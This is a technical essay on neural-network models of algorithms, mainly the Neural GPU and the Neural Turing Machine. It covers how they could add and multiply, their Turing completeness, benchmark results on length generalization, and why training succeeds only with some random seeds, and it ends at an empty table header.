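A local rule written by hand can do the whole addition. Suppose each cell separately stores its own bit, a bit in transit and a carry. At every update, the plus sign trades places with the bit on its right, and that bit then keeps moving left by one cell per update. The bits of the second number therefore set off one after another, lowest first, while the bits of the first number stay where they are. The first moving bit stops at cell 1, the only cell with nothing but zeros to its left. Each later bit stops at the first cell it reaches whose left neighbor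 has finished. When a bit arrives, the cell adds its own bit, the new bit and its left neighbor's carry. It keeps the sum bit, and the cell on its right can use the carry at the next update.

| Update | Cells with bits of the second number | Addition | Sum bit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | | | |
| 4 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | | | |
| 5 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | cell 1: 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 2, 4, 6 | cell 2: 1 + 0 + 1 | 0 | 1 |
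| 7 | 3, 5 | cell 3: 1 + 0 + 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | cell 4: 0 + 0 + 1 | 1 | 0 |

At update 9, cell 5 takes over the last carry, if there is one. For $d$-bit numbers, the rule needs $2d + 1$ updates, which equals the input length $n$. The network has $n$ steps of two layers each, so it has enough time even if each update takes both layers.

This rule shows only that addition is possible with local updates. No one has shown that a trained Neural GPU uses it, and training could well produce a quite different rule that spreads each bit over many numbers and all four columns.

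The idea of moving bits until they meet is an old one in research on cellular automata. Squier and Steiglitz (1994), in *Programmable Parallel Arithmetic in Cellular Automata Using a Particle Model*, perform arithmetic with particles that travel along a row of cells and collide. If the two numbers are already side by side, an even simpler rule will do. *Binary addition and multiplication in cellular space* describes an adder in which each cell has a sum bit $s_i$ and a carry bit $c_i$. After loading the two numbers, all the cells repeat

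$$(c_i',\, s_i') = s_i + c_{i-1},$$

where the right-hand side is a two-digit binary number, with the carry first. For 7 + 1, the loading step leaves sum bits 0110 and carry bits 1000. The sum bits then become 0010, 0000 and finally 0001, as the carry moves along by one cell per update. Numbers of $k$ bits need at most $k - 1$ updates after loading.

A single CGRU layer can carry out this update because it has gates. Suppose the bits are stored as −1 and 1. The new sum bit is the old one if no carry arrives, and the opposite if one does. A weighted sum followed by tanh can't compute this function, but a gate can if the candidate is the negated bit and the carry from the left sets the update gate to 1 for no carry and 0 for a carry. The new carry is 1 only if both bits are 1, which a weighted sum with a threshold can detect. Large weights also push the tanh close to −1 or 1, so small errors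 in the stored bits shrink at every update instead of building up. A network with weights like these could add numbers far longer than any in its training data.

Some evidence suggests that trained networks also have difficulty moving the bits into place. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) trained networks with 24 maps on three layouts: one number after the other with leading zeros, the same without leading zeros, and one number directly above the other. Addition succeeded most often with the numbers aligned and least often without the zeros. Multiplication showed the opposite pattern, with aligned numbers making the task harder. They also briefly tried an attention mechanism that could shift whole blocks of data across the grid, but it did not improve results.

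They do not explain why alignment hurts multiplication. It should help less than in addition, though, because every bit of one number has to be combined with every bit of the other, so data has to move whatever the layout.

### Atrubin's multiplier

In long multiplication, bit $k$ of the product comes from adding $a_i b_j$ over all pairs with $i + j = k$, plus the carries from lower bits. Across all values of $k$, there are $d^2$ pairs for two $d$-bit numbers. A machine that handles one pair at a time needs four million steps for 2,000-bit numbers, far more than a Neural GPU takes.

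A. J. Atrubin published a way around this in 1965. His multiplier is a row of identical cells, each connected only to its neighbors. The first cell receives the bits of both numbers in pairs, lowest first: $a_0$ and $b_0$, then $a_1$ and $b_1$, and so on. It keeps the first two pairs and passes later ones to the second cell, which keeps the next two, and so on down the row. The first cell forms all the products that involve bit 0 or bit 1 of either number. For bit $k$ of the answer, these are at most four:

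$$a_0 b_k + a_1 b_{k-1} + a_{k-1} b_1 + a_k b_0.$$

The second cell forms the remaining products that involve bit 2 or bit 3, and so on. Each cell adds its products to the sum arriving from the cell on its right, keeps the carry for the next product bit, and passes the sum bit to the left. The product comes out of the first cell, lowest bit first.

The timing works because each cell keeps exactly two pairs. A pair takes one step to get from the first cell to the second, and the resulting sum takes one step to get back. During those two steps, the first cell advances by two product bits. The lowest bits in the second cell are $a_2$ and $b_2$, so its sums belong two places higher and arrive when the first cell has reached those places. The same timing holds between all other neighboring cells in the row.

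A row of 1,000 cells can therefore multiply two 2,000-bit numbers in about 4,000 steps. The multiplication still takes four million one-bit products, but many cells work at the same time. *Cellular Automata and Discrete Geometry* (2011) points out that the linear-time method for cellular automata is close to the one children learn at school, while the best result for sequential machines takes about $d \log d$ steps and relies on Fourier analysis. *Cellular Automata Algorithms for String Sorting and Integer Multiplication* (2017) gives a version of Atrubin's scheme that works in any number base and uses only four registers per cell.

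Kaiser and Sutskever cite this algorithm as the reason to expect that a Neural GPU can multiply. For 2,000-bit numbers, their network has 4,001 cells in each column and runs for 4,001 steps, so the space and time are of the right order. But Atrubin's cells receive their input gradually from one end and deliver the product at that end, one bit at a time. In a Neural GPU, the two numbers are laid out one after the other at the start, and the whole product must be in place when the network stops after step $n$.

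These differences don't affect whether a linear number of steps is enough. In *Which arithmetic operations can be performed in constant time*, Grandjean and Jachiet (2022) define linear-time computation on a cellular automaton so that all the output cells must finish at the same moment. They prove that running one such automaton after another still takes linear time overall, so a first stage could rearrange the input and a second could multiply. They also prove that any function computable in linear time can be computed by an automaton in exactly $cn$ steps, for some whole number $c$. Their proof uses a clock that runs alongside the computation, a "firing squad" automaton whose cells all enter a special state together after a set number of steps.

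However, the theorem does not give a value for $c$, and a Neural GPU with two layers always runs for exactly $2n$ updates. If $c$ is larger than 2, the network would have to combine several updates into one, which takes more numbers per cell or a wider neighborhood. Atrubin's algorithm makes it plausible that multiplication fits into 24 maps and $n$ steps, but only a trained network that multiplies correctly can confirm it.

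### Counting the work

Price and colleagues compare architectures by how the number of operations grows with the input length $n$. An ordinary recurrent network and a Neural Turing Machine both perform on the order of $n$ operations. The Neural GPU performs on the order of $n^2$, because it updates a number of cells proportional to $n$ at each of its $n$ steps. They argue that a network limited to a linear number of operations can't solve a task that needs more, such as multiplication.

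This comparison counts one access to memory as one step. But each soft access involves every row of memory, as Kaiser and Sutskever note in their criticism of the design. If the memory has as many rows as the input has symbols, $n$ accesses require $n^2$ row operations, and the total arithmetic grows as fast as in a Neural GPU.

The arithmetic in a Neural GPU step can do more independent work than the arithmetic in a Neural Turing Machine step. A Neural GPU can compute something different in each cell and keep all the results, while a Neural Turing Machine's head reads or writes only one vector at a time. The linear count for the Neural Turing Machine reflects this difference, but it doesn't prove that the machine can't multiply in $n$ steps, because a soft read can average $n$ rows at once, which is more than a constant amount of computation.

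The difference also affects training. If a Neural Turing Machine multiplied two 20-bit numbers by the school method, computing one single-bit product per step, it would need at least 400 steps, and backpropagation would have to pass through all of them. The Neural GPU has 82 layers for the same input. It has no such advantage in copying a sequence, because a Neural Turing Machine reads the sequence in $n$ steps and writes it in another $n$, so both machines take time proportional to $n$.

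The Neural GPU works in parallel, which suits graphics processors well, but it is a very inefficient way to multiply. Each cell needs about 15,500 multiplications per layer at each step. With two layers, four columns of 4,001 cells and 4,001 steps, multiplying two 2,000-bit numbers takes about 2 trillion multiplications, compared with four million one-bit products for the school method.

The Neural GPU is also slow at moving data because it has to pass the data from cell to cell. A Neural Turing Machine's head can jump from one end of memory to the other in one step when it searches by content. Price and colleagues note that cellular automata are often less efficient than ordinary computers because they, too, have to pass data from cell to cell.

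### Is it Turing complete?

A model of computation is Turing complete, or universal, if it can do everything a Turing machine can. Kaiser and Sutskever describe the Neural GPU as Turing complete and compare it to cellular automata. Price and colleagues go further, saying the Neural GPU "is a cellular automaton", a model known to be universal.

However, cellular automata are universal only if the number of cells has no limit. A Neural GPU has $4n$ cells for an input of $n$ symbols, and it can't add more during a computation. In *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) consider padding the input with as many blank symbols as the computation needs, but they call this only a partial solution. Someone would have to choose the amount of padding in advance, and no general method can determine how much memory a program will use before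 it runs.

They prove universality by a different route, which doesn't need extra cells. It goes back to Siegelmann and Sontag's proof for recurrent networks, where a single number stores an entire stack of bits. The number is a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. The stack 10, with 1 on top, becomes

$$\frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{16} = 0.8125.$$

To read the top bit, the network computes $4x - 2$ and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. In the example, $4 \times 0.8125 - 2 = 1.25$, which becomes 1. For the stack 01, $x$ is 0.4375, and the result is −0.25, which becomes 0. The network uses similar calculations to remove the top bit or add a new one. Two stacks can replace a Turing machine's tape, with one holding the cells to the left of the head and the other holding the rest.

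Pérez and colleagues show that a Neural GPU can simulate such a recurrent network. They use a grid one cell wide, in which each cell reads only itself and one neighbor. At step $t$, the gates let cell $t$ combine its symbol with the state of the cell before it, so a single state passes down the column as it would in a recurrent network reading one symbol at a time. The last cell then holds the whole input in compressed form and continues the computation alone for as long as necessary. The proof therefore hardly uses the parallel updates for which Kaiser and Sutskever chose the design.

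It also depends on several conditions:

- The numbers in the state are fractions of unlimited precision.
- The network may run for any number of steps, while the original stops after $n$.
- The activation functions consist of straight segments, unlike the original tanh and sigmoid. (A later version of the Neural GPU with diagonal gates, which can copy a value straight from a neighboring cell, uses such functions too.)
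- Each bias is the same all along the column. Otherwise, the number of weights would grow with the input and there would be no single fixed network.
- Positions outside the grid count as zeros.

The last condition matters because, as Pérez and colleagues prove, the network loses its universality if the grid wraps around, so that the last cell is next to the first. For example, if the inputs 0101 and 010101 are each placed on a ring, every 0 has a 1 on both sides and every 1 has a 0 on both sides. All the cells that start with 0, in either input, therefore stay identical to one another at every step, and so do all those that start with 1, so the network can't distinguish the two lengths. The hand-made addition rule also relied on an edge, to stop the first moving bit.

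According to Pérez and colleagues, the Turing completeness of Neural Turing Machines follows directly from Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem, because these machines extend recurrent networks. This result also requires unlimited precision. Under that assumption, the recurrent part is Turing complete by itself, so the result does not depend on the external memory.

On real hardware, the base-4 encoding quickly runs out of precision. Each bit on the stack takes up two binary digits of the number. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so it can hold a stack of about 12 bits, and a 64-bit number can hold about 26. Noise in the state would be even more damaging, because the network multiplies any error by 4 each time it removes a bit from the stack.

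With fixed precision and a fixed number of cells, the network has a finite number of possible states. The original grid at 32 bits per number has 3,072 bits of state for each input symbol. If the network ran forever, it would eventually return to an earlier state and repeat from there. In practice it stops after $n$ steps on an input of $n$ symbols, and an ordinary computer can simulate the run in time proportional to $n^2$. Some solvable problems provably take longer than that on any computer, so no choice of weights will make a Neural GPU solve them for every input length.

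More steps would let a Neural GPU compute more. Price and colleagues accept that a network could in principle run long enough to solve very hard problems, but they consider it "exceedingly unlikely" that gradient descent could train one that deep. Pérez and colleagues note that universality does not ensure that a network can learn algorithms in practice. A 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold also limits what any learner can infer from examples, whatever machine it uses.

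## What tasks did these networks learn, and at what lengths?

Graves and colleagues tested the Neural Turing Machine on five tasks. For each task, they trained one version with a feedforward controller, one with an LSTM controller, and an LSTM with no external memory. They tested copying, repeated copying and associative recall on inputs longer than those in training. For prediction and sorting, they reported results only at the training length.

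### Copying, once and repeatedly

In the copy task, the network sees a sequence of random eight-bit vectors and an end signal, then has to reproduce the sequence without further input. The training sequences had 1 to 20 vectors. Both versions of the Neural Turing Machine learned much faster than the LSTM and reached a lower loss. Graves and colleagues then tested the networks on sequences of 10, 20, 30, 50 and 120 vectors. Up to 50, the Neural Turing Machine made very few mistakes. At 120, it got a few single bits wrong and output one vector twice, so every later vector came out one place late.

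Per-bit accuracy would be a poor measure of this error. The vectors are random, so a misplaced vector still matches the correct one in about half its bits. Duplicating a vector a quarter of the way through the sequence would leave about 62% of the bits correct, and duplicating one three quarters of the way through would leave about 87% correct.

The LSTM failed beyond length 20, and the correct stretch at the start got shorter as the sequences got longer. If it had stored each of the first 20 vectors in its own slot, those 20 should still have come out right. Graves and colleagues took the shortening as a sign that the LSTM has trouble retaining information for long periods.

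The 2014 paper shows copies of only a few sequences. Janez Aleš trained the same design again in *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks* (2016) and tested it on 10,000 sequences of each length. Exactly half the bits were 1s in every test sequence and in no training sequence, so no test sequence could have appeared in training. The network made no errors at lengths 10, 20 and 30. It got 13 sequences wrong at length 50 and 36 at length 120, each by a single bit. At length 120, six times the longest training length, it copied 99.6% of sequences exactly and duplicated no vectors. The design can therefore copy well beyond its training range, although these figures don't show how often training produces a network this good.

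In repeat copy, the input also includes a number, and the network has to output the sequence that many times, followed by an end marker. This requires a nested loop and counting. Training used sequences of 1 to 10 vectors and 1 to 10 repetitions. The Neural Turing Machine learned faster, but the LSTM also solved the task perfectly within the training range. Graves and colleagues suggest that the LSTM did better here than on plain copying because the sequences were shorter and the LSTM was larger.

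They then doubled the sequence length and, separately, the number of repetitions. The LSTM failed both tests. The Neural Turing Machine copied the longer sequences almost perfectly. With more repetitions, it still copied fairly accurately but no longer tracked the number of repetitions, and it emitted the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh.

Graves and colleagues blame the way they supplied the count, as a single number scaled to have mean zero and variance one. If the scaling was based on counts from 1 to 10, a count of 10 became about 1.6 and a count of 20 about 5.0, more than three times the largest value in training. The training data doesn't determine how the controller should respond to such a value.

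Aleš's results complicate this explanation a little:

| Vectors | Repetitions | Wrong answers out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 78 |
| 20 | 20 | 104 |
| 10 | 20 | 4,418 |

Doubling the count alone caused errors in 44% of sequences, but doubling both the count and the length caused errors in only 1%. If the unfamiliar count were the only cause, both tests should have produced many errors. Aleš doesn't explain the difference.

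### Recall, prediction and sorting

In associative recall, the network receives a list of items, each made of three six-bit vectors. It then receives one of the items again and has to output the one that followed it in the list. Training lists had 2 to 6 items. The Neural Turing Machine's loss was close to zero after about 30,000 training sequences, while the LSTM's had not reached zero after a million. The Neural Turing Machine learned faster with a feedforward controller than with an LSTM controller, and did better on long lists. With the feedforward controller, it was nearly perfect on lists of 12 items, and its average loss on lists of 15 was below 1 bit per sequence.

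The average loss for 15 items, just below 1 bit per answer, doesn't show how many answers were wrong. An answer has 18 bits, so guessing gives a loss of 18 bits. When a network gets a bit wrong, it has given the correct value a probability below one half, which adds more than 1 bit to the loss. An average loss of 0.02 bits therefore means that at most 2% of the answers are wrong, but an average just below 1 bit is possible even if nearly all of them are.

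The task called dynamic N-grams tests whether a network can collect statistics as it runs. A random table gives the probability that the next bit is 1 after each of the 32 possible runs of five bits. Graves and colleagues drew a new table for every sequence and generated 200 bits from it, which the network had to predict one at a time. Since the table kept changing, memorizing one was useless. For this task, the best possible prediction has a formula:

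$$P(\text{next bit} = 1) = \frac{N_1 + \tfrac12}{N_1 + N_0 + 1}$$

$N_1$ and $N_0$ count how often a 1 and a 0 have so far followed the current five bits. If a 1 has followed three times and a 0 once, the prediction is 3.5/5, or 70%. The Neural Turing Machine did slightly but significantly better than the LSTM, but never quite matched the formula. The test sequences had 200 bits, like the training sequences, so the experiment did not test length generalization.

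For priority sort, the input was 20 random vectors, each with a priority between −1 and 1, and the correct output was the 16 vectors with the highest priorities, in order. Both Neural Turing Machines did far better than the LSTM. The feedforward version needed about 508,000 weights, compared with 17,000 for copying. Every input had 20 vectors, so a procedure that works only for 20 vectors would have scored just as well as a general one. Across the five tasks, only copying, associative recall and the copying part of repeat copy gave good evidence of a procedure that works at longer lengths.

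### The Neural GPU on arithmetic

Kaiser and Sutskever tested much longer inputs and scored the outputs by exact match. They compared the Neural GPU with two other networks. One was an LSTM with soft attention and about 200,000 weights, compared with the Neural GPU's 30,000. They trained it with the same curriculum and other techniques as the Neural GPU. The other was Armand Joulin and Tomas Mikolov's recurrent network with a stack, a memory that gives access only to the item stored last. Kaiser and Sutskever trained it with Joulin and Mikolov's code.

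| Task | Neural GPU | Stack network | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 20 bits (longest in training) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition, 25 bits | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Addition, 100 bits | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Addition, 200 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Addition, 2,000 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplication, 20 bits (longest in training) | 100% | not tested | 0% |
| Multiplication, 25, 200 and 2,000 bits | 100% | not tested | 0% |

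The Neural GPU made no errors at 100 times the longest training length. Kaiser and Sutskever stopped testing near 2,000 bits because of limits in their program. They describe the Neural GPU as the first neural network to learn an algorithm whose running time grows faster than the length of its input. However, each figure comes from the best of 729 training runs. The test numbers were also random, so they would almost never contain the long carry chains on which Neural GPUs later turned out to fail.

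In *Can Active Memory Replace Attention?*, Kaiser and Bengio (2016) suggest that the LSTM with attention did so badly because a single attention mechanism tends to focus on one place. To add 1250 and 2315 when one number follows the other, a network has to attend to a digit of each at the same time. An LSTM can already hold the carry in its state, and with two attention mechanisms, one for each number, it could in principle move through both numbers together.

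The simpler tasks were copying a sequence, reversing it, writing it out twice, and sorting a string of bits so that all the 0s come first. After training on sequences of up to 41 symbols, the Neural GPU made no errors on these tasks at any tested length, up to 4,001. Copying is trivial for this design because the input already occupies the cells from which the network reads the answer. The task is harder for a Neural Turing Machine, so the two copying results aren't comparable. Reversal is harder than copying for the Neural GPU because the first symbol has to travel the length of the grid.

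Addition also needed little data. Some networks trained on 100 examples of each length, instead of 10,000, still added 200-bit numbers correctly. Kaiser and Sutskever never trained a good multiplier on so few examples.

They had less success with decimal numbers. A wider state of 128 maps was enough for the other tasks, but they could not train a network to multiply long decimal numbers. Price and colleagues did this a year later with larger networks that they trained in easier number bases first. A network with 128 maps failed when they trained it on decimal multiplication from the start, but succeeded when they began with binary numbers and moved to base 4 and then decimal. They report that their networks learned all the decimal arithmetic operations, and that one got fewer than 1% of products wrong for random pairs of 100-digit numbers. It did much worse on numbers with a regular pattern.

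Tasks that combine several operations were harder still. A Neural GPU could not learn to multiply three binary numbers when trained on that task from the start. After learning to multiply two, it fitted the training examples for three but got every longer test case wrong. Randomly varying the number of factors during training gave the best results, though they were far from perfect.

Price and colleagues also trained a network to evaluate binary arithmetic expressions containing addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, following the usual order of precedence. After training on expressions of 41 symbols, it got 30% exactly right at 201 symbols. Guessing would almost never give a correct multi-digit answer, so the network had learned a good deal about evaluating expressions, but the result was much weaker than for a single addition or multiplication.

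### Matching the memory to the task

These experiments used different tasks, lengths and scores, so they don't show which kind of memory a given task needs. To study that question, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*. They classified the tasks with the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks sets of strings by the simplest machine that can recognize them. Tasks that turn one string into another are ranked by the simplest machine that can produce the output.

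| Class | Simplest machine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed number of internal states | Is the number of a's even? |
| Context-free | The same, plus a stack | Reverse a string |
| Context-sensitive | The same, plus a tape of limited length | Add two binary numbers |

A stack returns the last item first, which is the order needed to reverse a string. To write a string out twice, the machine has to read the whole string and then go back to the first item. One stack isn't enough for this, so the machine needs a tape.

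Delétang and colleagues tested plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, transformers, a recurrent network with a stack and another with a tape. Transformers, the design behind most large language models, apply soft attention to all positions of a sequence at once. The tape network is a simplified relative of the Neural Turing Machine. Its head can write, move to a neighboring cell or jump, but it can't search by content. The researchers trained all the networks on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500.

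Plain recurrent networks and transformers failed to generalize on tasks above the regular class. LSTMs could also handle tasks that need only a counter. Only networks with a stack or tape generalized on context-free and context-sensitive tasks. More data and longer training did not help the other networks, even when they had enough capacity to fit the training examples perfectly.

This agrees with the 2014 copying results and with theory that assumes realistic precision, rather than the unlimited precision assumed in the proofs of Turing completeness. With realistic precision, a plain recurrent network can recognize only regular languages, while an LSTM can also count by repeatedly adding 1 to a stored number.

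Delétang and colleagues scored the networks generously. They reported the percentage of individual output symbols that were correct, so a network could score well without getting many whole answers right. On a task with binary outputs, guessing gives about 50%. They also used the best of ten runs, because they wanted to find out whether a design could learn the right algorithm at all. This scoring makes the networks' failures more convincing than their successes.

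Delétang and colleagues note that even networks with a stack or tape can't handle binary multiplication, because they perform only one step per symbol.

### A Neural Turing Machine that runs in parallel

Faria and Candido Junior used a similar set of tasks in February 2026 to test a faster Neural Turing Machine. The original is slow because the controller can't compute step 100 until it receives what the heads read at step 99. The new version, P-NTM, computes head movements and new data from the current input alone. To make this possible, they removed the controller's recurrent state, the path from the read heads back to the controller, and the search by content.

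Every memory update then has the form

$$v_t = \alpha_t v_{t-1} + \beta_t,$$

where $v$ is one number in memory and the network can work out every $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ in advance. Two successive updates can be merged into one of the same form:

$$v_{t+1} = \alpha_{t+1}\alpha_t\, v_{t-1} + \big(\alpha_{t+1}\beta_t + \beta_{t+1}\big)$$

A graphics processor can merge neighboring updates in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. This method, called a parallel scan, processes 65,536 steps in about 16 rounds, given enough processors. A similar method uses Fourier transforms to combine the head movements.

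P-NTM also sets any shift weight below 0.01 to zero at test time and rescales the rest, in place of a sharpening stage. This makes a movement perfectly sharp whenever one direction has nearly all the weight, so the blur can't build up.

P-NTM has no controller state, so it keeps track of its place in a computation by using each symbol it outputs as its next input. In the experiments, a simplified GRU layer placed in front of it also helped by summarizing earlier inputs, and this layer can itself run in parallel.

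Training used inputs of 1 to 40 symbols, and the tests used 41 to 120, with 128 random inputs of each length. The table shows exact match for the best of ten runs:

| Task | Original design | P-NTM | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (even or odd count) | 100% | 100% | 9% | 27% |
| Moving around a ring of five positions | 100% | 100% | 4% | 56% |
| Reversing a string | 100% | 100% | 14% | 21% |
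| Writing a string twice | 100% | 100% | 9% | 65% |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 | 100% | 100% | 6% | 42% |
| Binary addition | 100% | 100% | 12% | 22% |

These are the strongest published results here for the 2014 design, but on three of the tasks (parity, moving around the ring and arithmetic modulo 5), the training outputs included intermediate results as well as answers. For example, the correct parity output for the input aaabba is 010001, where each digit is 1 if the number of a's so far is even and 0 if it is odd. Only the last digit is the answer, and the others are intermediate results. The network therefore learns from an execution trace, and at each step it needs only the previous digit and the next letter. Faria and Candido Junior acknowledge that P-NTM may struggle without such intermediate steps, whereas the original design can in principle track them in its controller.

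For reversal, duplication and addition, the output was only the answer. The addition result is therefore the closest to Kaiser and Sutskever's experiment, which also trained on inputs of up to 41 symbols. But an input of 120 symbols holds two numbers of only about 60 bits each, while the Neural GPU was tested on numbers of 2,000 bits.

P-NTM was 3.6 to 18.5 times as fast as the original, depending on the length of the input. It processed 65,536 vectors in 0.28 seconds, compared with 5.2 seconds for the original. Running one step at a time, it took 4.0 seconds, so nearly all the gain comes from parallelism. P-NTM can run in parallel when the whole sequence is available in advance, as it is in training, but it has to run one step at a time when it generates an answer symbol by symbol. The parallel method also needs memory that grows with the length of the sequence.

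### Why transformers took over

Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) write in *To Infinity and Beyond* that Neural Turing Machines and Neural GPUs "were ultimately not widely adopted". No experiment has established why, but training costs and language probably mattered more than arithmetic.

The original Neural GPU translated poorly. Kaiser and Bengio trained it to translate English into French, and it scored below 5 on BLEU, where good systems scored above 20. They attributed most of the problem to the network choosing each output symbol from its final state, independently of the others. This does no harm in arithmetic, where each problem has only one correct answer, but a sentence can have several good translations, and the network may mix them. For "thank you very much", it could take its first word from "merci beaucoup" and its second from "je vous remercie", which gives "merci vous".

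Letting each word depend on the one before it reduced the network's uncertainty, but BLEU stayed below 5. Kaiser and Bengio then added a second stage, which writes each chosen word onto an output tape and updates the whole grid before choosing the next. This Extended Neural GPU scored 29.6, compared with 26.4 for a GRU network with attention and slightly more weights. Attention had been invented to reduce the loss of quality on long sentences, but the Extended Neural GPU lost less quality on them than the GRU network did.

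Kaiser and Bengio use the term active memory for a memory in which every part changes at every step, whereas attention changes only a small part of the memory or none of it. Their result shows that active memory could match attention in translation, at least in 2016. But it was slower, taking 1.7 seconds per step compared with 1.2 for the attention network. The size of the grid also fixes the length of the output, so the system had to try every length from that of the input to twice that and keep the most probable result. A simple guess at the length avoided this search but lowered BLEU by 0.3.

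The second stage also removed much of the advantage of a parallel design. Each grid update in this stage depends on the previous one, so even in training the network has to process the output one word at a time.

The transformer, introduced in a 2017 paper that Kaiser co-wrote, avoids this. During training the correct output is already available, so a transformer can process all positions at once, and it uses the same number of layers for short and long sequences. The small transformers in Faria and Candido Junior's tests had five layers, while a Neural GPU needs 82 for an input of only 41 symbols, and training has to store the results of each layer. Price and colleagues found that a Neural GPU with 128 maps did not fit into their graphics processor's 12 gigabytes of memory until they changed their program. Faria and Candido Junior also criticize Neural Turing Machines and similar designs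 because their step-by-step memory operations are hard to run in parallel, which makes them hard to train at a large scale.

The fixed number of layers in a transformer also limits it. A carry that runs through a 2,000-bit addition is a long chain of steps, each dependent on the one before. A network whose depth grows with the input can follow the chain step by step, but a transformer that gives its answer directly has to compress it into a few layers. Writing out intermediate steps helps because the transformer runs through all its layers again for each symbol it writes.

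### Small transformers on arithmetic

The addition score of 22% in Faria and Candido Junior's table is an average over lengths 41 to 120. A network that was perfect up to length 58 and always wrong after that would get about the same score. It was the best addition score among four versions of the transformer. Three versions encoded each symbol's position in the sequence, each by a different method, and the fourth, which scored the 22%, had no position information. The rotary method, which many large language models use, scored only 6% on addition and no more than 7% on any task.

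Malach and colleagues gave networks much more help, including an external memory tool with pointers. The network can create a pointer, move it one symbol left or right, and read the symbol there. It can also read the steps it has already written. They trained the networks on complete execution traces of long addition and counted an answer as correct only if the entire trace and the final result were right.

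After training on numbers of up to 5 digits, an LSTM and a newer recurrent design called Mamba both added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. Transformers with the same training and the same tool did not generalize to longer numbers. For multiplication, the first number had up to 10 digits in training and the second had 1 or 2. The table shows the longest first number on which each network scored above 5%, with its accuracy at that length:

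| Network | Times a 1-digit number | Times a 2-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1,000 digits (100%) | 1,000 digits (100%) |
| LSTM | 500 digits (100%) | 100 digits (100%) |
| Transformer (Pythia) | 20 digits (79%) | 14 digits (12%) |
| Transformer (Mistral design) | 13 digits (25%) | 20 digits (33%) |

The LSTM's success depends on the tool. Malach and colleagues prove that a network with a state of fixed size can't solve such tasks at every length without repeated access to an outside memory, however many steps it writes down. Such a network has finitely many states and so can produce only finitely many different answers, while the number of possible sums keeps growing as the inputs get longer. When they removed the tool or the written steps, the networks generalized little or not at all.

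The pointers work much like the heads of a Neural Turing Machine, but they move by whole positions, and the training data give the correct move at every step. The networks therefore don't have to learn where to look through gradient descent, and they don't need soft attention. They learn to carry out a procedure that someone else has written.

Results on puzzles are just as uneven. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues, 2026), the best small transformer trained on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 solved 81% of larger block-stacking puzzles, but no model solved more than 0.1% of the larger puzzles of three other kinds.

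These scores don't measure what current large language models can do with arithmetic. Such a model can write out a long calculation, or it can write a short program and run it. Python adds whole numbers exactly at any length that fits in memory. If a model gets a 1,000-digit sum right by running Python, it has shown that it can write the program and copy the numbers correctly, but Python did the addition.

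## Why does training succeed with some random seeds and fail with others?

For each result, Kaiser and Sutskever trained 729 networks, one for each combination of three values for six settings ($3^6 = 729$), and each with its own seed. Usually only a few of the 729 worked on 2,000-bit numbers, though many worked on 40 or even 200 bits. They also trained 729 versions of the stack network they used for comparison on addition, so the comparison was fair in that respect.

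A larger experiment shows how rarely training produces a network that multiplies accurately. Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks*, trained Neural GPUs on 20-bit multiplication and tested them on 200-bit numbers. In a table covering 7,290 runs, 28 networks trained without added gradient noise had an error below 1%, compared with 58 trained with random noise added to the gradients. If each version had 7,290 runs, which the paper doesn't make quite clear, the success rates are 0.4% and 0.8%. Even at the lower rate, a search over 729 runs would find at least one such network 94% of the time, so an excellent best result is compatible with a method that fails in more than 99% of runs.

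### The training aids

Kaiser and Sutskever used five techniques to improve these odds. One was a curriculum that started with short numbers and moved to longer ones. The network moved from 6-bit to 7-bit numbers, for example, only after it got more than a set share of the 6-bit problems, such as 90%, completely right. One batch in five instead used a random length between 1 and 20 bits, which probably kept the network from losing what it had learned about other lengths.

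Another technique, parameter sharing relaxation, addresses the difficulty that when every step uses the same weights, changing one weight alters all the steps at once. Kaiser and Sutskever started with six separate sets of weights and used them in rotation, so that the network could do different things at different steps. A penalty in the loss pulled each weight toward its average across the six sets, and the pull grew stronger each time the curriculum advanced. At the longest training length, they averaged the six sets into one and continued training with it. Networks with 24 maps had trouble fitting even the training examples for multiplication without relaxation, but almost all of the 729 networks trained with it fitted them.

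Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers to zero during training. Kaiser and Sutskever applied it to the whole mental image at every step, with rates of 6%, 9% or 13.5%. They suggest that it leads the network to store information redundantly. Without dropout, none of their models trained to multiply worked on 2,000-bit numbers.

The gate cutoff described earlier also belongs to this set of techniques. It keeps stored numbers from fading over thousands of steps.

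Gradient noise is meant to move the weights out of poor local minima and flat regions early in training. Neelakantan and colleagues changed each gradient $g_t$ to

$$g_t + N(0, \sigma_t^2), \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \frac{\eta}{(1+t)^{0.55}},$$

where $N$ is a random number from a normal distribution and $t$ counts training steps. With $\eta = 1$, their value for the Neural GPU, the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.08 after 10,000 steps. Noise also helped neural random-access machines find an item in a linked list: 34 of 300 runs reached perfect accuracy with it and 4 of 300 without it.

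Kaiser and Sutskever also multiplied the noise by the share of outputs that were not completely correct, so it disappears once the network fits the training examples. The noise can help a network reach a solution, but it can't move the network away from a solution that fits every short example and fails on long ones.

### Fitting the examples is the easier part

Price and colleagues tested these aids more systematically. For each version of the network, they trained about 15 seeds on each of 13 tasks, roughly 195 runs in all. They then counted the runs with an exact-match rate above 99%. The table shows these success rates on the training data and on much longer inputs:

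| Version | Training, 24 maps | Training, 128 maps | Longer inputs, 24 maps | Longer inputs, 128 maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
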